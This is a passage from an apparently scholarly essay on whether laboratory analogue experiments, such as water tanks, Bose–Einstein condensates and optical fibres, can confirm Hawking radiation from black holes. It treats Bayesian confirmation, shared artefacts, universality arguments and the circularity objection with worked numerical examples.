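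That condition is easy to meet if the sources are independent given X, but much harder if they aren't. Suppose a laboratory repeats the same type of condensate experiment, with independent chance errors in each run. The runs all test the same proposition A, that the model of the condensate is adequate. Enough runs would establish A, but A is imperfect evidence for X because the model could be adequate even if X is false. L therefore levels off at P(A|X)/P(A|¬X) = 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and Delta at 0.16. One perfect experiment would have the same effect, leaving the probability of M at 0.74.

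A similar ceiling would apply to different media if their models were adequate or inadequate together. Water, rubidium gas and glass are different materials, but in all of them dispersion stops the wavelengths from shrinking near the horizon. Perhaps dispersion protects the thermal spectrum in every laboratory medium, while black holes have nothing equivalent. In that case all the experiments could succeed even if X is false, and a tenth medium would add little beyond the second. In the extreme case, where the adequacy of one model guarantees the adequacy of all the others, Delta is 0.108 after one success, 0.147 after two, and never more than 0.16. Theorem 2 still holds for its network, but that network treats the different media as separate tests of X, and how separate they are depends on the physics.

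### Unanimous results and shared artefacts

Dependence can also enter through the experiments themselves. An artefact is a signal that comes from the method or the set-up and not from the effect under study. We can add to the network a variable for an artefact common to all the experiments, with an arrow to every piece of evidence but none to M. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this artefact is present, and that if it is, every experiment succeeds whether or not X is true. The probability that n experiments all succeed is then

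0.1 + 0.9 × 0.76ⁿ if X is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.41ⁿ if X is false.

Dividing the first number by the second gives L, which goes into the same formula for Delta as before.

| Successes, no failures | Delta if sources are independent | Delta with a possible shared artefact | Probability of the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.150 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.177 | 28% |
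| 4 | 0.277 | 0.182 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.319 | 0.082 | 74% |

Delta peaks at four experiments and then falls. After ten successes out of ten, a physicist should be less confident in M than after the first success. Without the artefact, each experiment has a 24 per cent chance of failing even if X is true, because the fluid may misbehave or the apparatus may miss the signal. Ten successes in a row would then have a probability of only about 6 per cent, whereas the artefact makes them certain. A long unbroken run is therefore evidence of the artefact, and if the artefact is present, the run carries no information about X.

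In this example, a single failure would make the evidence strong again, because it would rule out the artefact. Nine successes and one failure give a Delta of about 0.315, almost four times the Delta from ten successes. If genuine experiments never failed when X was true, Delta would keep rising towards 0.27 with each success.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect for other kinds of evidence. In one example, a Roman pot was made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of pots come from workshops whose process makes the test positive 90 per cent of the time, wherever the clay is from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests and then falls back towards one half. In another example, witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If one line-up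 in ten thousand is badly biased against the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty.

These results belong to a debate about the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that the thesis can fail. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with two from separate instruments, where any instrument might be unreliable. In their model, an unreliable instrument is a randomiser that in effect tosses a biased coin for each report. A randomiser will sooner or later give conflicting reports, so two matching reports from one instrument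 give us more reason to trust it.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that scientists worry about systematic bias and seldom about instruments of that sort. When the OPERA experiment appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, a second run with exactly the same set-up would have taught scientists little, because a hidden bias would have produced the same result again. The ICARUS experiment was more useful because it had a different detector, although it shared the neutrino beam.

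A small example shows how much the type of unreliability matters. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one has a 20 per cent chance of giving a positive report.

| Evidence | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| One positive report | 0.69 |
| Two, from separate instruments | 0.84 |
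| Two, from one instrument that may be a randomiser | 0.88 |
| Two, from one instrument that may have a systematic bias | 0.69 |

In Claveau's model, a second report from a single biased source neither raises nor lowers the probability of the hypothesis. When analogue experiments share an artefact, a second positive result can lower it, because each medium tests a different consequence of X, and some of these consequences can fail even if X is true. Claveau and Grenier study this structure in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, with one source reporting on two consequences of a hypothesis. In one of their examples, each consequence holds only a third of the time even if the hypothesis is true. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79, and the second lowers it to 0.67. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08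 to 0.39 and then to 0.67. Here a second report on the same consequence would have supported the hypothesis more strongly than the report on a different one did.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* is more favourable to variety. The thesis also fails in its model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases, and the rate of false positives relative to true ones matters most. The paper also explains that agreement never looked suspicious in some earlier models because they left out systematic bias and the random errors that even reliable instruments make. The example with the 10 per cent artefact includes both, and Delta would not fall without them.

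It is hard to think of one physical fault that would affect a water tank, a cloud of atoms and a glass fibre alike, but there is at least a partial example of a shared artefact. Pairs can be produced without a horizon, as in the flume, and Belgiorno and colleagues say that their simple model of this process extends straightforwardly to water and to optical media. An experimenter who looked only for pairs could therefore get a positive result in both without having made a horizon in either. This artefact would not make every experiment succeed, because the pair production may be very weak and vanishes at the borderline where a horizon is about to form. Experimenters can also check for it at low frequencies. As the frequency falls, the number of excitations from a flow without a horizon falls in proportion, whereas the number in thermal radiation grows.

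I find the human causes more plausible. Claveau's list of systematic biases includes researchers who adjust a procedure until the output fits what they already believe, and peer review that favours a certain kind of result. Analogue experimenters know exactly what Hawking's formula predicts, and Leonhardt complained that the analysis of the condensate used only data from where theory predicted a signal. If laboratories published only their successes, the published results would all agree, whether or not X was true.

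We can't measure the dependence between sources just by seeing how often they agree. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that several reports can agree because the reporters used the same data, talked to one another, or had the same training. These situations can produce the same correlation but call for different networks and different conclusions.

Experimenters may do better to rule out an artefact than to add a medium. In the example above, a fifth success would lower Delta from 0.182 to 0.173. Checks that reduced the chance of the artefact from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise Delta to 0.265 with only the existing four successes.

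### Theorem 3 and the choice of source system

Dardashti and colleagues also conclude that, all else being equal, physicists will learn more about black holes from media whose fundamental physics they are less certain about. They base this on their Theorem 3, according to which Delta for a single source falls as P(A) rises. On this view, superfluid helium-3 would be a better choice than a Bose–Einstein condensate, which physicists understand well through Bogoliubov's theory of weakly interacting gases. The idea has some appeal, since we should learn less from an expected success than from a surprising one.

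The trouble is that P(A) depends on three other numbers:

P(A) = P(X) × P(A|X) + P(¬X) × P(A|¬X).

Raising any of the quantities that determine P(A) raises P(A), but the effects on Delta differ. The table shows four ways of raising P(A) from 0.60, its value in the running example, to 0.66. The reader can check them with the one-source formula.

| What changes | P(X) | P(A given X) | P(A given ¬X) | P(A) | Delta |
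|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| Only P(A given X) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.122 |
| P(A given X) and P(A given ¬X), each by a tenth | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.112 |
| Only P(X) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.085 |
| Only P(A given ¬X) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.071 |

Two of the changes raise Delta and two lower it. The experiment has the same overall chance of success, 0.662, in all four altered cases, so surprise cannot explain the difference. All four cases satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is false in general.

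The mistake is in how the proof combines the three effects. It works out how fast Delta would change if P(A|X) alone produced the whole change in P(A), then does the same for P(A|¬X) and for P(X), and adds the three rates together. In the running example the correct rates are about +0.24, −0.66 and −0.30 per unit of P(A), and they add up to −0.73. For a rise of 0.06 in P(A), that sum would take Delta down to about 0.065, which is lower than any row of the table. A real change has to divide the rise in P(A) among the three causes. Its effect, for small changes, is a weighted average of the rates, with weights that add up to one, and the average can be positive or negative. (The published rate for P(A|¬X) also contains a sign error, which carries through to the final expression, but correcting it would not rescue the argument.)

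Whether we learn less from a better-understood medium therefore depends on what physicists understand better about it. If they have independent grounds for expecting the effect in this medium, whether or not X is true, P(A|¬X) is high and the advice is right. If they know how to keep out turbulence and other nuisances, the model is more likely to work whenever high-frequency physics is harmless in that medium, whether or not X is true. Both conditional probabilities then rise by the same factor, as in the third row of the table, and Delta goes up slightly. Dardashti and colleagues give good control of the set-up as one reason for assigning a high P(A), and modelled this way, control is an advantage.

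Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) prefer an account based on material analogy, and in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* they object to the advice on practical grounds. Their example is an experiment that Mertens and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which particles hop along a one-dimensional lattice. A sudden change makes the hopping rate depend on position, which creates a counterpart of a horizon. The evidence for a thermal effect comes from comparing how many particles an observer would measure before and after the change. Nobody could interpret that comparison without knowing a good deal about the lattice. Nappo and Cangiotti also doubt that the effect would be more surprising in an exotic medium, since it is surprising enough in a familiar one. They point out that physicists who want variety can get it from several familiar media.

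The formula for Delta can account for the practical part of this objection. Theorem 3 holds P(E|A) and P(E|¬A) fixed, but real signals are harder to distinguish from false ones in a poorly understood medium. Suppose P(A|¬X) is 0.45 in a familiar medium and 0.30 in an exotic one. If experiments distinguish real signals from false ones equally well in both media, Delta is 0.071 for the familiar medium and 0.108 for the exotic one. If P(E|¬A), the chance of a false signal, is 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the exotic medium, Delta for that medium drops to 0.069, slightly below the value for the familiar one.

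A system can still give experimenters some evidence even if they don't fully understand it. Thébault and Okasha (2026) argue for this in *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry* with the example of Galileo, who used a telescope when scientists knew rather little about how it worked or whether it was reliable. A badly understood medium can also meet the conditions of Theorem 1, although the resulting Delta may be very small.

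## Universality arguments as the ground for the shared variable

Most of the figures for Delta so far use a prior of 0.6 for X, the claim that ultra-high-frequency physics does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum. Dardashti and colleagues base their confidence in X on a universality argument, a theoretical or empirical reason to think an effect is universal. They hold that such an argument keeps the prior for X from being very low, while the trans-Planckian problem keeps it from being very high. The argument also has to justify the arrow from X to M.

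### Robustness and universality

An effect is robust if, within one type of system, it does not depend on the details of the microphysics. It is universal if it is the same in different types of system. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, discuss the example of the sex ratio, which is about one to one in many species. The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained this by noting that members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back towards one to one. This happens in a herd of five hundred deer and in a herd of five thousand, so the ratio is robust against changes in population size. It also happens in finches, so the ratio is universal.

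Hawking radiation would be robust if a given type of black hole had the same thermal spectrum whichever theory of quantum gravity is true. It would be universal if the spectrum were also thermal for other types of black hole and for fluids, cold atoms and glass. (Usage varies. The philosopher of science Grace Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, uses "robustness" as an umbrella term for both.)

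Experiments in several media are evidence of universality, but they do less to establish robustness. Each medium has one microphysics, which physicists mostly know, but nobody knows the microphysics of a black hole. To predict what black holes do, physicists need the thermal spectrum to survive under every microphysics that remains possible, or at least under the actual one.

### Why a fluid and a magnet agree

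Physicists understand universality best in critical phenomena. If we heat water in a sealed vessel under enough pressure, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 374 °C the difference disappears. If we heat a magnet, its magnetisation also falls to zero at a definite temperature. Close to this critical temperature, T_c, the magnetisation follows a power law:

magnetisation ∝ |t|^β, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c.

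The number β is a critical exponent. In the fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour takes the place of the magnetisation. β is about 0.33 both for fluids and for magnets in which each atom can point only up or down. With this value, a magnet that comes ten times closer to its critical temperature keeps a little under half of its magnetisation. The forces between water molecules are very different from those between atomic magnets, so it is surprising that the exponents agree.

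In the 1930s, Lev Landau proposed a theory that replaces fluctuating quantities with their averages. It gives an exponent of one half, which is wrong in three dimensions because fluctuations dominate there. Far from the critical temperature, an atom's direction is correlated only with those of nearby atoms. Close to it, aligned patches of every size appear, and the correlations extend over very large distances even though the forces still act only between near neighbours. Small and large scales can then no longer be treated separately. Gryb and colleagues compare this with the trans-Planckian problem, which also arises because the separation of scales breaks down.

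In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson dealt with the problem by using the renormalisation group, a procedure with three steps:

1. Average over the fluctuations with the shortest wavelengths, so that they drop out of the description.
2. Shrink all lengths by a fixed factor, so that the shortest remaining wavelength becomes as short as the shortest one was before.
3. Rescale the strength of the field, so that the equations regain their original form.

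The new equations have the same form as the old ones but different coupling constants, which give the strengths of the interactions. One then repeats the procedure many times. Some couplings, called irrelevant, shrink towards zero. Suppose that each round doubles the length scale and halves a certain coupling, which starts at 0.9 in one material and 0.1 in another. After ten rounds the scale is about a thousand times larger and the couplings are about 0.0009 and 0.0001, so the difference between the materials has almost vanished. Other couplings grow, as does the distance from the critical temperature, which is why an experimenter has to set the temperature so precisely.

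At the critical temperature, the description approaches a fixed point, where further rounds change nothing. The fixed point determines the critical exponents, so all materials that approach the same fixed point have the same exponents. The fixed point a system approaches depends only on its symmetries and the number of spatial dimensions. A fluid and an up-or-down magnet share both, so they have the same exponents.

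The same reasoning establishes both robustness and universality. Changing the forces between a fluid's molecules, or replacing the fluid with a magnet, changes only the starting point, and the procedure still leads to the same fixed point. The forces must be short-range, among other restrictions, but physicists know enough about these materials to tell when the restrictions hold. The measured exponents also agree well with the calculated values.

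### Changing the physics at short wavelengths

Nobody can carry out this procedure for a black hole, because it would have to start from a quantum theory of gravity. In *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* (2005), Unruh and Schützhold instead left the short-wavelength physics largely unspecified and asked what conditions it would have to meet for Hawking's result to hold.

They represented the unknown physics by a changed dispersion relation, the rule that connects a wave's frequency with its wavenumber k, which is large for short waves. For light in empty space the frequency is proportional to k, and all wavelengths travel at the same speed. Unruh and Schützhold used the rule

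Ω² = k² − F(k),

in units where the speed of light is 1. Here Ω is the frequency for an observer who is falling freely into the black hole. The function F is negligible for long waves and matters only near the Planck scale. If F is positive, short waves are slower than light, and if F is negative, they are faster.

Using the earlier picture of the black hole as a river, we can trace an outgoing wave back in time towards the horizon. In Hawking's derivation, the wave gets shorter without limit. With a positive F, it also gets slower as it gets shorter, until it is too slow to move against the current, so it must have come from outside the black hole. Forwards in time, a very short wave drifts in towards the horizon, stretches, speeds up, turns round and escapes. With a negative F, the short wave comes from inside the horizon.

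The outgoing wave is a mixture of two short incoming waves, one with positive frequency for the falling observer and one with negative frequency. If u and w are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, Unruh and Schützhold's equations give

w/u = e^(−πω/κ),

where ω is the frequency of the outgoing wave and κ is the surface gravity of the black hole. F determines the wavenumber of the short waves, but this has the same size for both and cancels out of the ratio. Quantum theory also requires that u² − w² = 1, and w² is the average number of particles the black hole emits at that frequency. Combining the two equations gives

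w² = 1 / (e^(2πω/κ) − 1),

which is a thermal spectrum at Hawking's temperature, whatever the details of F.

This result holds only to lowest order, leaving out corrections that grow with the ratio of the surface gravity to the Planck scale. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, this ratio is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the corrections should be tiny. According to Leonhardt, the condensate experiment was a borderline case, so in this respect real black holes fit the theory better than their analogues do.

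The derivation covers many functions F, but not every way in which physics could change at the Planck scale. Unruh and Schützhold therefore looked for more general conditions. They concluded that the crucial point is the state of the waves as they leave the Planck scale near the horizon. In *Recreating Fundamental Effects in the Laboratory?* (2010) the example is an astronaut who falls through the horizon and notices nothing special there. If space is empty for the astronaut, someone who hovers outside the black hole should detect thermal radiation. Unruh and Schützhold give three assumptions that together would ensure the right state:

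- Freely falling frame: if physics at the Planck scale singles out one state of motion, contrary to relativity, it is that of free fall near the horizon and not that of the black hole itself.
- Ground state: the very short waves start in their state of lowest energy, as a freely falling observer would define it.
- Adiabatic evolution: processes at the Planck scale are much faster than any change in their surroundings, so the waves stay in the lowest state as they stretch, much as the water in a glass stays level if we carry it slowly.

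For a fluid flowing through a nozzle, moving with the fluid corresponds to free fall, and the motion of the nozzle's walls corresponds to that of the black hole. *Black hole entanglement entropy regularized in a freely falling frame* cites several other studies that support the same conditional result. They recover Hawking's temperature to leading order with a changed dispersion relation, provided that space is empty for freely falling observers.

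### How the conditions could fail

Unruh and Schützhold also constructed cases in which their assumptions fail and the radiation differs from Hawking's prediction. In one, short waves lose energy to something at rest relative to the black hole, not relative to the falling observer. This coupling would damp the waves in still surroundings, but near a horizon it damps only those with positive frequency and amplifies those with negative frequency, essentially as wind raises waves on water. The ratio e^(−πω/κ) no longer holds, and the spectrum is no longer thermal. The calculation is classical, and Unruh and Schützhold warn that it does not carry over directly to quantum fluctuations. They argue, though, that even a weak coupling could strongly excite the short waves. For fermions, such as electrons, a suitable mixture of filled and empty states could leave the black hole with no radiation.

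The ground-state assumption is also doubtful if short waves travel faster than light. They would then come from inside the black hole, ultimately from the singularity at its centre, and it is not obvious why they should start in their lowest state. *Sensitivity of Hawking radiation to superluminal dispersion relations* (2008) describes a case in which the lowest state of the short waves is the one for an observer at rest in the laboratory, so the free-fall and ground-state assumptions both fail.

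Adiabatic evolution fails if some waves with wavelengths near the Planck length have very low frequencies. Unruh and Schützhold's example is the dispersion relation ω² = sin²k + m², in Planck units, with a small m. The frequency falls to m at k = π, so even slow changes in spacetime far from the black hole can excite these short waves before they reach the horizon.

The three assumptions are sufficient for Hawking's result but may not all be necessary, so a failure does not always rule out thermal radiation. But Unruh and Schützhold write that their counter-examples "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial". They conclude that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation is an open question.

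This limits how far their argument supports the Bayesian network. Physicists can investigate whether the assumptions hold in a laboratory fluid, for instance whether the short waves interact with the walls, but they can't do this in a black hole. On this argument, the fluid and the black hole have in common only that the spectrum stays thermal wherever the assumptions hold.

Suppose X is this conditional claim, and let q be the probability that black holes satisfy the assumptions. If they do, the probability of M is 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, as in the running example. If they don't, the probability of M is 0.1 either way. The gap between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X) then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.8q, and Delta and its limit shrink by the same factor. With q at one half, a single success raises the probability of M by 0.054 instead of 0.108, and any number of successes by at most 0.16 instead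 of 0.32. Dardashti and colleagues define X more broadly, so in their version some of the doubt about whether black holes satisfy the assumptions would belong in the prior for X.

### Hawking radiation and the renormalisation group

Gryb and colleagues compare the renormalisation group with three families of argument for Hawking radiation, one of which relies on changed dispersion relations.

Another argument relies on Einstein's equivalence principle, according to which gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The Unruh effect is the prediction that a detector accelerating in empty space should register heat. By the equivalence principle, a detector hovering near a horizon should register heat too. If the Unruh effect is robust, one might expect Hawking radiation to be robust as well.

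The remaining family of arguments relies on symmetries of the horizon. Close to the horizon, the field equations reduce to those of a simpler theory with one dimension of space. A symmetry breaks down in the quantum version of that theory, and this breakdown requires the presence of particles with the spectrum Hawking predicted.

The table summarises their assessment. Physical plausibility is how well an argument applies to realistic systems, not just idealised ones. Comprehensiveness is how many measurable quantities it covers. An argument is integrated if its reasons for robustness and its reasons for universality are consistent with each other.

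| Quality | Renormalisation group | Equivalence principle | Horizon symmetries | Changed dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | High | Low | Moderate | Low for black holes |
| Universality | High | Modest | Low | High |
| Physical plausibility | High | Low | Low | High |
| Comprehensiveness | High | Low | High | Low |
| Empirical support | High | None | None | Some, from analogues |
| Integration | Yes | No | No | No |

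The equivalence principle does not help with the trans-Planckian problem, because almost all the radiation that reaches a distant detector at late times comes from waves that were shorter than the Planck length near the horizon, and the argument does not cover these. The thermal form of the Unruh effect also survives only some changes to short-wavelength physics. It survives a cut-off that respects relativity, for example, but not one that singles out a state of motion.

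The argument from horizon symmetries covers a wider range of microphysics because its result depends on very general properties of the horizon's shape. But it assumes that the horizon is a smooth surface with a fixed position, even for the shortest waves, and it leaves out the black hole's formation by collapse and its slow evaporation, so it is unclear how far the result applies to real black holes.

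Gryb and colleagues consider the dispersion argument the most physically plausible of the three. It stays close to Hawking's own calculation and applies to any system for which a calculation of that kind exists. But a smooth function of k describes only the simplest way quantum gravity could affect a wave. In many proposals, the number of dimensions changes at very short distances or physics stops being local, and k may then be undefined. The argument therefore covers only a small part of the possible microphysics of black holes.

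This trade-off separates these arguments from the renormalisation group, where one proof covers both a change in the microphysics and a change of material. Gryb and colleagues suggest that a plausible reason for the trade-off is that the arguments are not integrated. They would like to see someone combine the dispersion and symmetry arguments, but it isn't clear that this is possible, since the symmetry argument assumes an unchanging black hole and Hawking's calculation depends on one that forms. They also note that no universality argument or analogue model deals explicitly with quantum fluctuations of the horizon and its backreaction. The 2026 optical fibre experiment by Procopio and colleagues may be a start on backreaction, though a laser pulse might respond to its own radiation quite differently from the way spacetime responds to Hawking radiation.

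Thébault co-wrote both this assessment and the paper with the Bayesian network. The two are compatible, since the network needs only a moderate prior for X. But Dardashti and colleagues cite Unruh and Schützhold's result as the reason for a prior above one half, and it is hard to justify a prior that high with an argument that has only a low degree of robustness for black holes. The main effect of the lack of robustness is to narrow the gap between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X).

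### Field's two conditions

Universality arguments work well for fluids and magnets but are weak for black holes, and this difference needs an explanation. In *Putting theory in its place*, Field (2021) distinguishes the strength of a universality argument from its relevance to a particular domain. Field argues that we should expect to construct an argument that is significantly relevant to a domain only if we know enough about the structure of its microphysics or can test its large-scale behaviour. In *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*, Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault find this convincing and apply it to inferences from a source system to a target system. A strong conclusion then requires either detailed knowledge of the microphysics of both systems or empirical access to the large-scale behaviour of both.

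Critical phenomena meet both conditions. Physicists knew from measurements that different materials had similar exponents before Wilson explained why, so they had evidence of universality without a full theory of it. They can also often predict the exponents of a new magnetic material before anyone has measured them, if they know its symmetries and the range of its forces.

Physicists have theories of how water, condensates and glass behave at short wavelengths, and they can measure what comes out of a laboratory horizon, so an inference from one of these media to another could also be fairly strong. Evans and colleagues expect both conditions to fail for black holes, because nobody can observe the radiation and there is no reliable theory of the microphysics. Experiments in more media would not change this, since they add knowledge only about the source systems.

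Field's conditions concern significant relevance, but Theorem 1 requires only that P(M|X) be greater than P(M|¬X) by any amount. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report that Field rejects significant confirmation but accepts incremental confirmation. As they understand Field, physicists might have enough empirical information to support a universality argument, and so justify a positive gap between the two probabilities, without knowing the microphysics of black holes directly. But if the gap were, for example, 0.08 instead of 0.8, even an unlimited number of media could raise the probability of M by no more than 0.032.

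Linnemann and Wüthrich doubt that even this much is available, and they argue from Field's own conditions. If physicists could observe the large-scale behaviour of black holes, they would not need the fluid experiments. If they had a well-confirmed microphysical theory that implied Hawking radiation, M would already be nearly certain, and an experiment on a fluid could add almost nothing. Linnemann and Wüthrich also do not see why someone with a good universality argument should stop at incremental confirmation.

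An intermediate case is possible, because "enough" knowledge of the microphysics need not be a complete theory. For critical phenomena, it is enough to know the symmetries, the number of dimensions and that the forces are short-range. Physicists might similarly find out whether Planck-scale physics singles out a state of motion, and which one, long before they have a full theory of quantum gravity. This could make it more probable that black holes satisfy Unruh and Schützhold's assumptions without making M certain, and experiments on fluids would then be stronger evidence. But Linnemann and Wüthrich are right that so far this is only a possibility. Until someone produces such an argument, any estimate of the difference between P(M|X) and P(M|¬X) is a judgement based on theory.

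## The charge of circularity

If only a theoretical judgement connects the fluid with the black hole, the experiments may add nothing to the theory. In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich argue that such experiments neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes, because every argument from the fluid to the black hole assumes what it is supposed to show.

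### The argument step by step

Their target is the second premise of the informal argument, that Hawking's framework is adequate for black holes. The objection has five steps.

1. A result from a fluid bears on black holes only if Hawking's framework describes real black holes under the relevant conditions.
2. Nobody knows whether it does.
3. An experiment on a fluid cannot settle this, because it tests only the framework for the fluid. Experiments in further media cannot settle it either.
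4. If the framework does describe black holes, it follows that they radiate.
5. So anyone who argues from the fluid to the black hole has already assumed that black holes radiate.

A dispute among physicists illustrates the first step. After the improved condensate experiment of 2019, Steinhauer took the featureless, thermal spectrum of the sound as a hint that real Hawking radiation carries no information about what fell into the black hole. Quanta Magazine reported that most researchers in quantum gravity disagreed, and that the key issue was whether spacetime at the horizon can be treated as smooth. Someone who doubts that it can will not be convinced by a condensate that behaves as if it were smooth.

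For the second step, Crowther and colleagues review the evidence for quantum field theory in curved spacetime, the theory behind Hawking's calculation. They find only two major predictions specific enough to test it: Hawking radiation and a pattern of slight variations in the density of the early universe. Astronomers have measured this pattern, but the prediction also depends on inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. A rival called string gas cosmology gives the same measurable predictions without using quantum field theory in curved spacetime. The theories of the fluids are much better supported, because physicists have tested theories such as Bogoliubov's on systems just like those in the experiments.

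Crowther and colleagues also question the universality argument of Unruh and Schützhold, which relies on Planck-scale physics having one preferred state of motion, contrary to relativity. Conventional experiments suggest that such a violation is unlikely, except under strict conditions. Crowther and colleagues admit that this does not settle the matter, since defenders of analogue confirmation could use a different universality argument.

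### Targets that researchers can check

Almost every experiment involves some extrapolation. A physicist who studies vortices in water expects the results to hold for air. Crowther and colleagues reject the explanation that this is legitimate because water and air are the same kind of thing, while water and black holes are not. They argue that in physics two systems are of the same kind for a given purpose if equations of the same form describe them under the relevant conditions. Water, smoke and liquid helium may all be of one kind for the study of vortices, and a pendulum and an electrical circuit are of one kind for the study of resonance.

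Physicists can set a pendulum swinging and see whether it resonates as the circuit does, but they cannot test a black hole in this way. Crowther and colleagues therefore define an analogue experiment as one whose target is inaccessible. They call the word "analogue" an "act of dignified restraint", by which physicists acknowledge how little they can find out about the target. In a simulation, as they use the term, researchers do not even suppose that the source is the same kind of system as the target. A computer program, for example, may do no more than produce output that fits the equations. But comparing a simulation with its target, where possible, can give researchers grounds to trust it.

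On this definition, an experiment's status can change. If astronomers detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, the experiments on fluids would become conventional experiments, and physicists could use them to learn more about black holes. Until then, Crowther and colleagues give them the same standing as an analogy on paper. They compare the experiments to Jacob Bekenstein's 1972 proposal that the area of a horizon behaves like entropy. Physicists regarded that proposal as a formal curiosity until Hawking calculated that black holes have a temperature. The comparison leaves out that an experiment can fail, whereas an analogy on paper produces no new evidence.

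Crowther and colleagues describe being able to check the target as sufficient for confirmation. That would rule out confirmation from the fluids only if it were necessary, so their case depends on the circularity argument.

### What the network assumes

The first step of that argument is too strong. Yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease even in someone whose heart turns out to be healthy. Similarly, a result from a fluid can be relevant to whether Hawking's framework describes black holes even if it doesn't describe them. The second step is right, and the network allows for it by giving M a probability well below 1. The third is right about direct tests, but it rules out indirect evidence only if M and A have no uncertain assumption in common, which is the point in dispute. The fourth step poses no problem for the network.

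The conclusion in the fifth step does not hold for the network, because nobody has to assume M. A physicist who thinks Hawking's framework is almost certainly wrong might give M a probability of 0.05 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false. If this physicist also gives X a probability of 0.3, the prior for M is 0.022. With the fluid from the running example, a successful experiment raises it to 0.028. The increase is tiny, but it occurs even though the physicist started out believing that M, the argument's supposed assumption, was almost certainly false.

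Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, distinguish two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and such an argument can never rationally convince an opponent. It is rule-circular if it uses a form of reasoning to show that the same form of reasoning is reliable. The informal argument at least looks premise-circular, because its second premise is that Hawking's framework is adequate, but the Bayesian version does not.

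Crowther and colleagues concede that the Bayesian version assumes less. It requires only that black holes possibly behave as Hawking's framework describes, and it yields only an increase in probability. They still find it circular, because in their view drawing the arrow from X to M presupposes the correlation between black holes and laboratory systems that the experiments were supposed to establish. They also find it absurd that laboratory work could make physicists ever more certain of Hawking radiation "without ever looking at a black hole", though they note that the increase in certainty is generally bounded.

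Part of this complaint would apply to any evidence. Suppose an astronomer points a detector at a small black hole and receives the signal predicted for Hawking radiation. To learn anything from it, the astronomer must already have given the radiation a probability above zero, and must think the signal more likely if the radiation exists than if it doesn't. Nobody would call that begging the question. But the astronomer can justify the second assumption by testing the detector on sources that are already understood. The corresponding assumption in the network is that P(M|X) is greater than P(M|¬X), and nobody can test this on a black hole whose radiation is already known.

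### Which part of X the experiments support

One answer is that the inequality almost follows from the meaning of X. If ultra-high-frequency physics is harmless everywhere, it is harmless in black holes, which removes one possible reason for Hawking's framework to fail. M is therefore more probable if X is true than if X is false, and a sceptic can hardly deny this.

But this makes the inequality too easy to satisfy. A general statement about fluids and black holes has a part about fluids and a part about black holes, and an experiment on a fluid might support only the first. The table shows two ways a physicist might distribute 100 equally likely possibilities.

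| High-frequency physics is harmless in | Fluid and black hole unrelated | Fluid and black hole tend to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 70 |
| The fluid only | 20 | 10 |
| The black hole only | 15 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 15 |

For simplicity, we assume that each framework is adequate exactly when high-frequency physics is harmless in its system, and that the experiment is perfect. In both columns, the fluid's framework has a probability of 0.80 and Hawking's has 0.75. X is true only in the first row.

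In the middle column, P(M|X) = 1 and P(M|¬X) = 15/40 = 0.375, while P(A|X) = 1 and P(A|¬X) = 20/40 = 0.5. All four conditions of Theorem 1 hold. Yet a successful experiment leaves 80 possibilities, and M is true in 60 of them, so the probability of M is still 0.75. Delta is therefore zero, although the one-source formula would give 0.09.

The formula fails because the theorem also requires M and E to be independent once we know whether X is true, and here they aren't. Among the 40 possibilities in which X is false, the fluid is safe in 20. The black hole is safe in none of those 20, but in 15 of the other 20. So if X is false, a success with the fluid counts against Hawking's framework, and this exactly cancels the support that comes through X. The middle column is the earlier network with two unconnected parts, and X is only a name for the conjunction of its two assumptions.

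In the right-hand column, a success leaves M true in 70 possibilities out of 80, so its probability rises from 0.75 to 0.875. How a success affects M's probability therefore depends on which column is closer to the truth. We cannot settle that with an experiment on a fluid, because we would have to compare the fluid with the black hole. Successes in several media may show that laboratory systems tend to agree with one another, but we can extend that conclusion to black holes only if they are like laboratory systems in this respect.

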